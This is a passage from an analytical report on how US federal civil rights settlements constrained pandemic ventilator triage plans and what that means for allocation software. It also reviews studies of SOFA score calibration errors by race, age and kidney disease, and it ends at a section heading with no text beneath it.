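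The triage provisions are not permanently secure. The court dismissed the states' remaining claims without prejudice, so the states can file them again. The Justice Department also took a narrow view of disability discrimination in its June 2026 opinion, which led to the settlement. It concluded that institutional treatment is discriminatory only when no legitimate, nondiscriminatory factor weighs in its favor. If officials applied the same test to ventilator allocation, a state could defend almost any weight given to survival or life expectancy by naming a medical goal it serves.

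## What the federal settlements of 2020 and 2021 allow and forbid

Most of the positions that HHS took on triage in 2024 had already appeared in agreements that OCR reached during the pandemic. Each agreement followed objections to specific passages in a plan, so comparing the plan before and after the agreement is one of the best ways to learn how OCR applies the law to a triage rule. The comparison also yields limits precise enough to check in software.

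### From the first complaints to the March 2020 bulletin

Disability groups filed a complaint against Washington State on March 23, 2020, and one against Alabama the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* reports that Washington had recommended palliative care for patients with "loss of reserves in energy, physical ability, cognition and general health." Alabama's emergency plan told hospitals not to give ventilators to people with certain intellectual and cognitive disabilities. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* also cites a review that found 26 states with public ventilator guidelines in early 2020, 11 of which recommended excluding some adults.

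OCR responded on March 28 with a bulletin, HHS's *Civil Rights, HIPAA, and the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). It told hospitals that civil rights laws remained in effect, and that they should not deny disabled people care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgments about a person's relative "worth." They should base decisions on an individualized assessment of the patient's own condition, using the best available objective evidence. In the copy on the Justice Department's website, the sentence about denying care refers only to disability. HHS now quotes that sentence on its own website with the words "or age" added.

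In the bulletin, OCR did not mention ventilators, survival scores or life expectancy, and it acknowledged that a hospital need not make changes that would fundamentally alter a program or impose an undue burden. It also suggested that the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, which shields people who use emergency medical products from some lawsuits, might provide immunity from some civil rights claims. The ACLU (2020) called that inaccurate. If OCR was right, some patients who lost a ventilator could not have sued, and OCR's own enforcement would have mattered more.

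### What each plan said and what replaced it

Alabama settled first, on April 8. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), a 2010 annex to the state's emergency plan allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia," and appeared to allow exclusion based on age. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria were still on state web pages and it was unclear whether they applied. The state agreed to remove the links and announce that the criteria were not in effect. It also promised that future guidelines would not single out certain disabilities or use age cut-offs, and that it would not interpret its current guidelines that way.

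Pennsylvania's plan lowered disabled patients' priority. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), advocates complained on April 3 that the plan listed specific impairments that lowered a patient's rank, and that it scored patients on "preexisting conditions that are disabilities" without assessing them individually. By April 16 the state had removed the automatic penalties, required individualized assessments and ruled out judgments of quality of life or worth. Pennsylvania's agreement is more relevant to software than Alabama's, because a ranking program can disadvantage people through points without barring anyone.

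Tennessee's resolution took three months and produced much more detailed terms. The Center for Public Representation's *Evaluation Framework for Crisis Standard of Care Plans* (2020) quotes the old plan, which kept some patients out of the hospital altogether, including people with "advanced untreatable neuromuscular disease" who needed help with daily activities or long-term ventilation. Patient B would have been excluded if the disease had progressed far enough. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that the state removed its diagnosis-based exclusions and stopped considering long-term life expectancy. The state also barred giving patients lower priority because age or disability made them need more treatment, allowed modifications to its survival score and protected patients' personal ventilators. The Disability Rights Education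 & Defense Fund (DREDF), one of the groups behind the complaint, noted in *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) that OCR had never before addressed resource use, score modifications or personal ventilators.

Utah followed on August 20. Its plan had excluded people with "known severe dementia" who needed help with daily activities, and the complaint also named advanced neuromuscular disease and cystic fibrosis. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), Utah accepted all of Tennessee's terms and went further. It dropped resource use as a criterion for everyone and told hospitals to remove resource use and long-term life expectancy from their own plans. It also barred hospitals from pressing patients to give up life-sustaining treatment and from imposing blanket do-not-resuscitate policies because of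 a shortage. The Arc's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge Raises Bar* identifies the rule on blanket policies as another first for OCR.

On January 14, 2021, OCR announced that it had also helped North Carolina, the Indian Health Service, and two regional groups in Texas revise their plans along the same lines. Texas had no statewide standard, so Disability Rights Texas' *New Crisis Care Guidelines Protect Older Adults, Disabled* (2021) presented the regional guidelines as models for one. That March, the state's medical, hospital and nursing associations joined disability groups in writing to the governor in Disability Rights Texas' *Urgent Recommendation Regarding Mass Critical Care Guidelines* (2021).

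Arizona's settlement came last, on May 25, 2021, ten months after advocates filed their complaint. The new plan contained essentially the same terms as Utah's, and the Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) lists race among the traits on which the plan forbids discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021), this was OCR's tenth pandemic deal over disability discrimination, and the earlier ones dated from the Trump administration. HHS's list of resolutions on crisis standards has only six entries, partly because OCR also settled complaints about other matters, such as hospital bans on visitors, and partly because the four January plans share one entry.

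### The limits in one table

"January 2021" in the table covers all four plans announced that month. "Unaddressed" means that OCR's announcements contain no specific term on the subject.

| Criterion | Status | Supporting agreement | Limit on a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by diagnosis | Barred | Alabama, Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | No diagnosis removes a patient from the ranking |
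| Automatic loss of priority for a disability | Barred | Pennsylvania | No penalty points for a diagnosis as such |
| Age cut-off | Barred | Alabama, Utah, January 2021 | No maximum age |
| Quality of life or a person's "worth" | Barred | Pennsylvania | No discount for living with a disability |
| Long-term life expectancy | Barred | Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | Weight b fixed at zero |
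| Expected length or intensity of treatment | Barred; in Tennessee, only when based on age or disability | Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | No weight on expected ventilator days |
| Short-term survival | Allowed with conditions | Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | Estimate from the patient's own current evidence |
| Survival score such as SOFA | Allowed with conditions | Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | A way to correct for long-standing impairments |
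| Taking a patient's own ventilator | Barred | Tennessee, Utah, January 2021, Arizona | Personal machines left out of the supply count |
| Pressure to refuse treatment | Barred | Utah, January 2021, Arizona | No shortage-driven prompts for do-not-resuscitate orders |
| How large a survival difference must be to count | Unaddressed | None | No limit from the agreements |
| Lotteries and priority for health workers | Unaddressed | None | No limit from the agreements |
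| Racial errors in a score, or extra priority for disadvantaged patients | Unaddressed | None | No limit from the agreements |

### Diagnosis, age and quality of life

A doctor may still consider a diagnosis as evidence of whether the patient will survive. The Center for Public Representation and its partners accept this, as long as the doctor assesses the particular patient. The agreements forbid denying patients care or ranking them lower because of a diagnosis alone.

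One such shortcut, used in many early plans, was outdated before the states adopted it. It excluded people with cystic fibrosis whose lungs could force out less than 30% of the normal amount of air in one second. The states had copied the rule from a 2004 Ontario plan, which was intended to exclude patients with conditions that killed more than half of those affected within one or two years. *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards* (Ne'eman et al., 2021) traced Ontario's citations to a 1992 study that relied on patient data from 1977 and 1989. By the time Ontario wrote the rule, patients with that level of lung function were already living longer than it assumed.

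A statistical model can repeat this mistake if its developer trains it on old records. The agreements also leave open whether a model may use a diagnosis code as one input among many. A hospital could argue that the model is individualized because it combines the code with the patient's current measurements. An opponent could reply that the code penalizes every patient who has it by the same amount, as Pennsylvania's list did. The hospital's position is stronger if the model measures how severe the disease is now, because two patients with the same diagnosis can then get different predictions.

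Alabama and Utah dropped their age cut-offs, but HHS goes further in its published guidance. Outside the regulatory exceptions, it generally prohibits any explicit use of age to deny or lower priority, even as one factor among many. It also says a state plan should not simply tell hospitals they may use age, since each hospital must justify doing so itself. A model with an age input is therefore legally riskier than it might appear from the regulations alone. Yet HHS also quotes with approval a December 2020 statement by the National Academy of Medicine and nine other organizations that lets clinicians consider age "under limited circumstances."

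The Texas guidelines are stricter than that statement and hard to apply consistently. The Southwest Texas Regional Advisory Council states that race, age and disability "are not independent predictors of survival" (STRAC, 2021). This is doubtful for age, and a hospital could test it on its own records. *Mass Critical Care Guideline for Adult Hospital and ICU Triage* (North Texas Mass Critical Care Guideline Task Force, 2023) tells doctors not to consider age when they judge survival, but it also lets them consult the APACHE score and the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, which both add points for age. To use these scores without considering age, a hospital would have to remove those points.

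Quality-of-life judgments caused less dispute. Ne'eman and colleagues found that state plans either avoided or prohibited them. But such judgments can still enter a ranking through other measures. The North Texas list of permitted tools includes the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well people can work and look after themselves. Someone who has used a wheelchair and a personal assistant for 20 years may rate low on it while in stable health. The Task Force requires doctors to modify any tool for patients with disabilities, so a hospital that feeds Karnofsky ratings into a program would need to build in that modification.

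Both Texas groups let a patient choose comfort care, so a tool can record that choice. The tool should not infer the choice from a disability, and under the terms on pressure, a hospital should not program it to ask patients to make that choice because beds are running out.

### Life expectancy and short-term survival

The agreements define short-term survival slightly differently. Tennessee allows providers to consider only "imminent" mortality, while Utah allows them to consider short-term mortality. HHS's list of best practices refers to death before hospital discharge or "imminently after" it, which Ne'eman and colleagues interpret as days or at most weeks. North Texas allows doctors to consider short-term survival after discharge only when two patients have the same chance of reaching discharge and are declining at the same rate, and even then not on the basis of age or disability.

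Whether a tool is allowed depends on the outcome its developer trained it to predict. A model that predicts death in the hospital fits all these versions, but one that predicts death within a year fits none, even if its screen displays the result as a "survival score." An auditor therefore needs to know what the model predicts as well as what weight it applies.

In the earlier example, setting b to zero gives the two ventilators to A and B and leaves out C, the 40-year-old with the longest life expectancy. Colorado never signed an agreement, but applying Tennessee's terms to its rule would remove the points for chronic illness and age. A would then drop from three points to one and move from last place to first, while B and C would keep their two points each.

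None of the agreements settles whether A's five-point advantage over B is large enough to count. STRAC sorts patients into broad groups and gives the lowest priority both to those least likely to survive with treatment and to those most likely to survive without it. The North Texas guideline sends patients to palliative care if survival to discharge is "unlikely," without giving a percentage. A programmer who turned that word into a number would make a value judgment that the Task Force left to doctors.

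### Length and intensity of treatment

The ban on considering expected treatment time can reduce the number of lives saved. Suppose one ventilator is free for 15 days. Patient E needs all 15 and has a 0.80 chance of survival. Three other patients, who would arrive one after another, each need five days and have a 0.70 chance. Treating E saves 0.8 lives on average, while treating the other three saves 2.1. Under Utah's terms, E still ranks ahead of each of them.

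Ne'eman and colleagues concede that ignoring treatment time saves fewer lives than a strictly efficient rule would. Like Bagenstos, they answer that disability law often accepts such tradeoffs. They also doubt that hospitals can make the forecasts an efficient rule would need, because in a pandemic nobody knows how many ventilators will be free or who will arrive next week. This second argument gets weaker as prediction improves, and if a hospital could forecast treatment times and arrivals well, the case for the ban on considering treatment time would rest almost entirely on fairness. The North Texas Task Force openly accepted the tradeoff, warning that favoring likely survivors would probably increase the length and intensity of treatment.

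The law was less clear before these agreements. *Valuing lives*, an analysis of triage under the Americans with Disabilities Act, found no clear answer in the case law. A patient could plausibly request extra ventilator time as a reasonable modification, but the argument weakened the more time the patient needed. OCR sided with patients in Tennessee and again in guidance to providers in February 2022. According to the law firm Barclay Damon's *HHS Issues New Guidance to Health Care Providers on Civil Rights Protections*, the 2022 guidance barred hospitals from refusing to admit disabled COVID-19 patients because they might need more resources, and might require hospitals to provide those resources.

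Tennessee's narrower wording would be hard to program. It bars counting treatment time "on the basis of age or disability," so a tool would have to separate the days due to a disability from the days due to the severity of the pneumonia. Ignoring expected treatment time for all patients is simpler and also satisfies Utah's version.

Removing that weight may not be enough. A program designed to save the most patients over a month will learn to prefer short stays, which free ventilators sooner, even without a setting for time. An auditor can test for this by giving the tool two patients with equal chances of survival but different expected stays. The agreements also bar duration of need as a reason to reallocate ventilators, so the same problem arises when a hospital reassesses patients already on them. STRAC recommends checking after 72 to 96 hours whether a patient has met clinical milestones,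 and a patient whose disability slows recovery could miss them. Rhode Island addressed this in November 2020 by allowing longer trials for disabled patients who need more time to improve.

### Survival scores and personal ventilators

OCR let states keep using SOFA on condition that hospitals modify the score when a long-standing impairment would raise it without raising the patient's risk of death. The North Texas Task Force applies the same condition to every tool a doctor consults, and its list of permitted tools includes "various proprietary artificial intelligence based tools" that the hospital has approved. It also allows a more accurate scoring system to replace SOFA if the new system meets the guideline's rules on discrimination. So a North Texas hospital may use an AI prediction as an aid, but a doctor must still make the judgment.

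A hospital can modify a score in several ways. Suppose a patient has a SOFA score of 10, and three of those points come from lifelong speech and movement impairments. Under New York's bands, a score of 10 puts the patient in the middle band. A hospital could subtract the three points, which would move the patient to the top band with a score of 7. The Center for Public Representation also suggests raising the cut-offs for that patient, and moving the edge of the top band from 7 to 10 has the same effect. STRAC instead replaces the score with clinical judgment when a patient's baseline would distort it.

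Subtracting points is easier to audit than clinical judgment, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Judgment can account for things the score omits, but it also allows the bias that the agreements were meant to limit. Either way, software needs a record of how the patient functioned before the illness as well as today's measurements. The modification also helps only patients whose impairment someone has noticed. James Tabery of the University of Utah warned in *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2* that even after the 2020 revisions, some protocols could have a disparate impact on patients with certain conditions, including diabetes.

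The agreements forbid hospital staff from giving a patient's personal ventilator to someone else. A tool that counts the hospital's supply must therefore leave out machines that patients brought with them. Laura Halvorson, a client of Disability Rights Texas who has muscular dystrophy and uses a ventilator 24 hours a day, had worried during a hospital stay that staff would reassign hers. The protection covers only the patient's own machine, so if she needed a more powerful hospital ventilator, she would still have to compete for one.

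### The legal force of the agreements

No court ordered any of these changes. OCR closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding that any of the states had broken the law. It called the Utah process voluntary and "forward-looking," a form of mediation that resolves a dispute without deciding liability. In Texas, North Carolina and Arizona, it described its role as technical assistance.

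The settlement terms bind, at most, the state or organization that accepted them, and some are firmer than others. Alabama made explicit promises about its future guidelines. But Utah, in HHS's account, "chose to update" its plan, and the announcement mentions no promise to keep the new version. None of the announcements describes a penalty for breaking the terms or gives patients a right to sue over them. The March 2020 bulletin is no more binding, since OCR labeled it a statement of policy and issued it without public comment.

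Arizona's voluntary agreement to revise its plan does not bind other states, so Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center overstated its effect when she said that states with similar standards must now change theirs. Other states must still obey the statutes behind it, however, and the agreements are good evidence of what OCR would object to. Hospitals can't rely entirely on having an approved state plan. When OCR closed the Pennsylvania case, it reserved the right to act against any hospital that applied the revised plan in a discriminatory way. Since 2024, HHS's Section 504 regulations have given many of the same terms a firmer legal basis in every state.

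OCR promoted the terms more as advice than as law. In June 2021, its acting director wrote to an Oregon state senator who had asked for help. In *Urgent, Time Sensitive Request for Technical Assistance in Oregon*, Frohboese (2021) explained that HHS does not typically take part in state lawmaking, then set out five "best practices" drawn from the agreements. The practices were still on HHS's website at its last review in June 2025.

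Advocates have criticized OCR for relying on persuasion. In *Rights Without Remedies Are No Rights At All*, the Partnership for Inclusive Disaster Strategies welcomed the 2022 guidance but complained that "meaningful and consistent enforcement has been absent." The timing of the settlements supports both OCR's approach and the criticism. Alabama settled 15 days after the complaint and Pennsylvania after 13, much faster than a lawsuit would normally have taken. Arizona took ten months, which would have been far too late for anyone who needed a ventilator in the meantime.

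### How state plans changed

Ne'eman and colleagues collected 58 crisis plans from 35 states, checking state websites in March, August and October 2020 and January 2021. Of these plans, 23 were revisions, made by 17 of the states. The other 18 states had not updated their plans, and half of those plans dated from before the pandemic.

The researchers gave each plan up to one point for each of five features: having no categorical exclusions, prohibiting long-term survival as a criterion, prohibiting resource intensity as a criterion, providing for score modifications, and protecting personal ventilators. A plan that did not use long-term survival or resource intensity, but did not prohibit it either, got half a point for that item. Each author coded some of the plans, and the lead author reviewed the coding and settled disagreements.

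States that had revised their plans were significantly more likely to have no categorical exclusions and to provide for score modifications. The five states that last revised their plans between February and May 2020 had plans much like those that had never been revised. The 12 that revised theirs between June 2020 and January 2021 did better on exclusions, resource intensity and modifications. Tennessee's agreement, the first to cover resource intensity and modifications, came at the end of June 2020.

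The exception was long-term survival, on which plans from the later period were no better than plans that had never changed. New Mexico, Arizona and Alabama added it as a criterion. Alabama's agreement with OCR had not covered the subject, and Arizona did not prohibit it until May 2021. The coding may explain part of this result. The researchers treated six-month and ten-year horizons alike, so a state that cut its horizon from ten years to six months would have shown no change.

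This timing is consistent with states copying the OCR terms, but it doesn't prove that they did. The study compared the texts of plans and did not trace why officials changed them. In the same months, advocates wrote to officials in 38 states, and the National Academy of Medicine and its partners published their December 2020 statement, which OCR had helped shape. The chi-squared test is also unreliable here, because comparing five states with 12 leaves at least one cell with an expected count of 2.5 or less. The index measures agreement with the disability movement's priorities, and Ne'eman disclosed consulting income from OCR, though the study was not part of that work. The direction of change is still hard to dispute, because every revision moved toward those priorities except those in the three states that added long-term survival and in Vermont, which added exclusions.

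### What the agreements left out on race

The main criticism of the agreements is that they did little about race. The Network for Public Health Law observed that they largely address age and disability, although the Center for Public Representation reports that many of the complaints also raised race claims. The clearest case is Arizona, where *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists people of color among the groups that the complaint said the state's plan harmed. The revised plan forbids racial discrimination in general terms, but the changes to its scoring and priority rules all concern disability, age or treatment need.

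In a separate bulletin on race from July 2020, OCR told hospitals not to make minority patients wait longer than similar white patients, or to refuse them admission or intensive care that similar white patients would get. A general ban was also worth adding to many plans. *Health Risks and Consequences of a COVID-19 Infection for People with Disabilities* cites a review in which only two-thirds of state plans explicitly ruled out race, disability and similar factors. But these measures address hospitals that treat patients differently because of race, so they don't correct a score that all hospitals apply identically but that overstates the risk for Black patients.

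The agreements' terms on life expectancy give their defenders a better reply. Ne'eman and colleagues argue that many life-shortening illnesses result from unequal living conditions and care, so ranking patients by long-term survival penalizes Black patients as well as disabled ones. Removing that criterion helps both groups, even though OCR justified the removal on grounds of disability and age.

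Score modifications could also help Black patients. In October 2020, Massachusetts revised its plan so that patients with chronic kidney disease could receive no more than two SOFA points, instead of four, for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and Ne'eman and colleagues describe the revision as extending a disability remedy to racial injustice. Elsewhere, under the terms that Tennessee accepted, a Black patient with stable kidney disease could often request a similar correction on the basis of disability, but a Black patient without a disability whose score is too high for another reason could not.

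## Survival scores and their errors by race and disability

The Massachusetts revision was based on the assumption that SOFA overstates some Black patients' risk of death. Research on more than 200,000 hospital patients has mostly confirmed this, although age may explain much of the error. There are also good reasons to expect errors for disabled patients, but hospitals rarely record the data needed to measure those errors.

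### Calibration by group

A score is calibrated when its predicted death rates match the observed ones. For example, if a calibrated score gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them will die. A score can be calibrated for all patients together but not for particular groups, because an overestimate for one group can cancel an underestimate for another. An auditor therefore has to check calibration separately for each group.

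In an invented example, a hospital has 200 ventilators and 300 patients who need one. It ranks patients only by predicted survival, so a = 1 and b = 0 in the general formula.

| Patients | True risk of death | Predicted risk | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from group 1 | 20% | 20% | First |
| 100 sicker patients from group 1 | 25% | 25% | Second |
| 100 from group 2 | 20% | 28% | Third |

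All 200 ventilators go to group 1, and 155 of the patients who get one survive. With correct predictions, group 2 would have received half the ventilators and 160 patients would have survived. The eight-point error alone ranked group 2's patients behind group 1's, although nobody had chosen to give them less weight. The error also caused five more deaths, so even a hospital that aims only to save the most people has a reason to correct it.

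The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of accuracy, can miss this problem. It is the chance that a patient who died was scored as sicker than one who lived, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Adding eight points to the predicted risk of everyone in group 2 doesn't change that group's AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. In real patient data, *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) found no systematic ethnic pattern in the AUCs of three intensive care scores, including SOFA, but all three overpredicted deaths, most noticeably for Black and Hispanic patients.

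### Deaths among Black and white patients with the same score

SOFA is only a point total, so researchers usually test its calibration by comparing deaths among patients with the same score. Miller, Han and colleagues did this in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) for 95,549 Black and white patients who entered intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups. But among patients with scores from 0 to 5, the most favorable band in Pennsylvania's rule, 2.7% of Black patients died, versus 3.8% of white patients. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, the odds of death in that band were 35% lower for Black patients.

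The paper's headline result is that Black patients had 2% lower odds of death at the same score. That figure comes from an interaction term between race and score, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap within a band. The gap was large in the top band, disappeared between 9 and 11, where the adjusted odds were equal, and reappeared at scores of 12 and above.

Miller and colleagues then raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, which equalized death rates between the eligible patients in the two groups. In a severe shortage, when only the top band gets treatment, this would have moved 15.6% of Black patients' stays into Pennsylvania's top band. In a mild shortage, when only the bottom band is denied treatment, it would have made 2.3% of their stays eligible, more than half of those the rule would otherwise have excluded.

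The 15.6% is probably too high an estimate of the share of patients ranked wrongly. The study's figures imply that 9.4% of Black patients with scores of 6 or 7 died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores. So the score overstated Black patients' risk, but that risk was still far above the 3.8% average for white patients in the top band. The two-point change equalizes the averages by adding higher-risk patients to a very low-risk group. A stricter test would compare Black patients just above the cut-off with white patients just below it.

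Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, studied patients who more closely resembled those in a ventilator shortage. They compared SOFA with LAPS2, the second version of the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score, in 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. LAPS2 had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SOFA, and was better calibrated. But both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients, so a more accurate score can still have racial error. Removing creatinine, the blood test behind SOFA's kidney grade, reduced the racial error.

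The study's two most quoted figures appear to describe the same patients as shares of different groups. The abstract puts 81.6% of Black patients in the lower-priority categories, which sounds like a share of all Black patients, and reports that the score wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest category. A post by one of the researchers, Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*, is clearer about the denominators. It reports that the score wrongly excluded about 81% of the Black patients in the lower categories, and that those excluded were about 9% of all Black patients. On that reading, the score wrongly excluded roughly 2,600 of 27,644 Black patients, and the lower categories held only about 11.5% of Black patients. The 9.4% is the better measure of how much the error affects Black patients as a whole.

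Smaller studies from the first COVID-19 wave looked at who gets high scores. Two of them come from the Yale New Haven health system and cover nearly the same patients, so they are not independent. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,554 hospitalized patients whose scores the record system calculated every four hours. In the first day, 19% of Black patients reached a score of 6 or more, compared with 13% of white patients. But 11% of the Black patients died in the hospital, compared with about 15% of the white patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 2,320 patients. After adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and seven chronic conditions, Black patients still had 49% higher odds of scoring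 6 or more.

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) applied a Massachusetts triage score to 498 intensive care patients in Boston. The score put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients. That group contained only a few dozen people, so the ratio is uncertain. The score counted chronic illness as well as SOFA, so SOFA may not explain the whole gap.

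In *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021) calculated daily priority scores at two Miami hospitals. They examined over a thousand records and found that their policy ranked racial groups alike, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Study Points to Importance of Crisis Standards of Care for Equitable Allocation*. Miller and colleagues objected that the Miami team had compared the share of each racial group at each priority level but not survival within the levels. In Miller and colleagues' own data, Pennsylvania's top band contained 68.0% of white patients and 66.9% of Black patients, but the two groups' death rates within it were quite different.

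That disagreement affected policy in New Jersey, which had adopted model guidance by Douglas White and Bernard Lo. According to Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2022), in *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*, White and Lo called worries about the guidance's racial effects "without evidence" and cited the Miami study. Schmidt and colleagues responded with the two larger studies, one of which Eneanya had co-written. The larger studies are much stronger evidence on the narrow question of whether SOFA gives the same ranking to Black and white patients with equal prospects.

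### Creatinine and kidney disease

Miller and colleagues also tested the six organ grades separately. Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney grade (an odds ratio of 0.91, where 1 means no difference), but higher odds than white patients with the same blood clotting grade (1.09). The other four grades showed no significant difference. The kidney grade is therefore the most likely place to find a measurement error that harms Black patients.

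Sudden kidney failure, which a triage team wants to detect, raises creatinine in the blood, but creatinine can be high for other reasons. On average, Black patients have higher creatinine than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Chronic kidney disease can also keep the level high for years. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of white patients. SOFA does not adjust for a patient's earlier creatinine level. Roy and colleagues stress that Black patients' higher scores have no intrinsic biological cause and reflect past and present inequality in health.

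Small differences in creatinine can determine who gets a ventilator. Suppose two patients have equally healthy kidneys and five points each from their other organs. One has a creatinine level of 1.1, which adds no points, for a total of 5. The other has a level of 1.3, which adds one point, and the total of 6 is outside Pennsylvania's top band. A third patient also has five points from other organs, but has had a stable creatinine level of 3.6 for years, which adds three. That total of 8 is outside New York's top band too. The Massachusetts cap of two points for chronic kidney disease would reduce it to 7, just inside New York's band.

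Dropping creatinine is the simplest way to correct the kidney grade and has the best evidence behind it, but it also discards the warning that a patient's kidneys have just failed. Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023), in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, list cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function, as a replacement. It would keep the warning, but only where the laboratory can return the result quickly. A hospital could also subtract the patient's usual creatinine grade, but this helps only patients who have an earlier test on file, and people with poor access to care are less likely to have one. None of these corrections uses a patient's race, unlike the two-point shift that Miller and colleagues simulated.

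### Age differences between the groups

Age may explain more of the error than creatinine does. SOFA ignores age, but older patients die more often than younger patients with the same score. In the data Miller and colleagues used, Black patients were 56.8 years old on average and white patients were 64.5. A score that ignores age will overstate the younger group's risk even if it measures every organ perfectly.

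The effect of age could be large. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), a study of 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals during the pandemic, found that each decade of life raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 additional SOFA points did. At that rate, an age gap of 7.7 years is equivalent to two points, the correction that Miller and colleagues needed to equalize death rates. The match is only suggestive, because the two studies covered different patients. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, a smaller racial difference remained, with the odds ratio moving from 0.98 to 0.99.

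The Yale data show a similar pattern. Among patients with scores below 6, Roy and colleagues found that Black patients had 47% lower odds of death than white patients. The white patients in the study were much older, with a median age of 75 compared with 62 for Black patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, chronic illness and social characteristics, the estimate no longer showed lower odds for Black patients, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

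Adding age to the score could remove more of the racial error than correcting creatinine, which leaves the effect of age in place. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a score that combined SOFA with age was better calibrated than SOFA alone for white, Black and Hispanic patients, though disparities remained. But adding age lowers the priority of older patients, so a hospital that does this would have to meet the legal conditions for using age.

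### Errors in the score and real differences in illness

A group can have high scores because the score is wrong or because its members arrive sicker. The two Yale teams interpreted similar findings differently. Roy and colleagues concluded that SOFA would deny care to Black patients whose outcomes were no worse, which suggests an error in the score. Tolchin and colleagues emphasized unequal housing, work and access to care, which can make people sicker before they reach the hospital. The adjusted results support the second interpretation more, since Black patients in the low-score group were no less likely to die than white patients of similar age and health.

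Comparing death rates at equal scores distinguishes the two problems. If Black and white patients with a score of 8 die at the same rate, the score is calibrated at that level, even if twice as many Black patients have an 8. Both problems can occur at once, and neither appears in every dataset. In the Rochester ventilator data, for instance, Black patients had lower SOFA scores than white patients.

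If the score is wrong, the remedy is better measurement, which can save more lives while treating the groups more fairly, as in the invented example. But if the patients really are sicker, even a perfect score will rank them lower. Changing that requires a value choice, such as a lottery, wider bands or extra priority for disadvantaged patients, and may save fewer lives. In a simulation that Mikell and colleagues describe, a SOFA-only rule left Black patients with a survival rate significantly below the average for all patients. A lottery removed the racial differences in survival but saved the fewest lives of the methods tested.

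Observed deaths are an imperfect standard for this test because they depend on the care patients received as well as how sick they were. In the data from Miller and colleagues, about 10% of white patients had a limit on their treatment, such as a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with about 6% of Black patients. Such limits could raise white death rates and make the score look biased against Black patients. The racial difference persisted, however, when the researchers analyzed only patients who received full treatment. The opposite distortion is harder to rule out. If Black patients received worse care and died more often because of it, their deaths would make an inflated score look accurate.

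### How often coarse scores produce ties

Errors matter less under rules with wide bands, because fewer patients have scores near a cut-off. The table applies three states' SOFA bands to the patients studied by Miller and colleagues. The chance of a tie is calculated from the share of patients in each band, assuming two patients arrive at random.

| Rule | Scores in the top band | Patients in the top band | Chance that two patients tie | Black patients' stays moved up by the two-point correction, severe shortage |
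|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 68% | 51% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 83% | 71% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 88% | 78% | 6.5% |

Only about 36% of these patients were on ventilators, but most of the Rochester patients on ventilators were also in New York's top band. Pennsylvania and Maryland also counted some chronic illnesses, which would separate some patients with the same SOFA score.

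Wide bands hide real differences in risk as well as false ones. In the same data, 3.6% of patients with scores from 0 to 5 died, compared with 10.8% of those with a 6 or 7, yet New York's rule treats them all as equal. When most patients tie, the tie-breaker decides most cases, so a tie-breaker based on life-years would bring life expectancy back into most decisions even if its formal weight is zero.

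An AI tool that ranks patients to the nearest percentage point produces few ties, so even a small calibration error can reorder patients throughout the queue. A finer score doesn't make the forecast more certain, and early forecasts are especially weak. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (2026) found that software can match senior specialists in calculating SOFA, but that the score predicts death best on the second day in intensive care, after a triage team has to decide. Miller and colleagues also note that scores can change enough within hours to reverse a triage decision.

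### The revised SOFA-2 score

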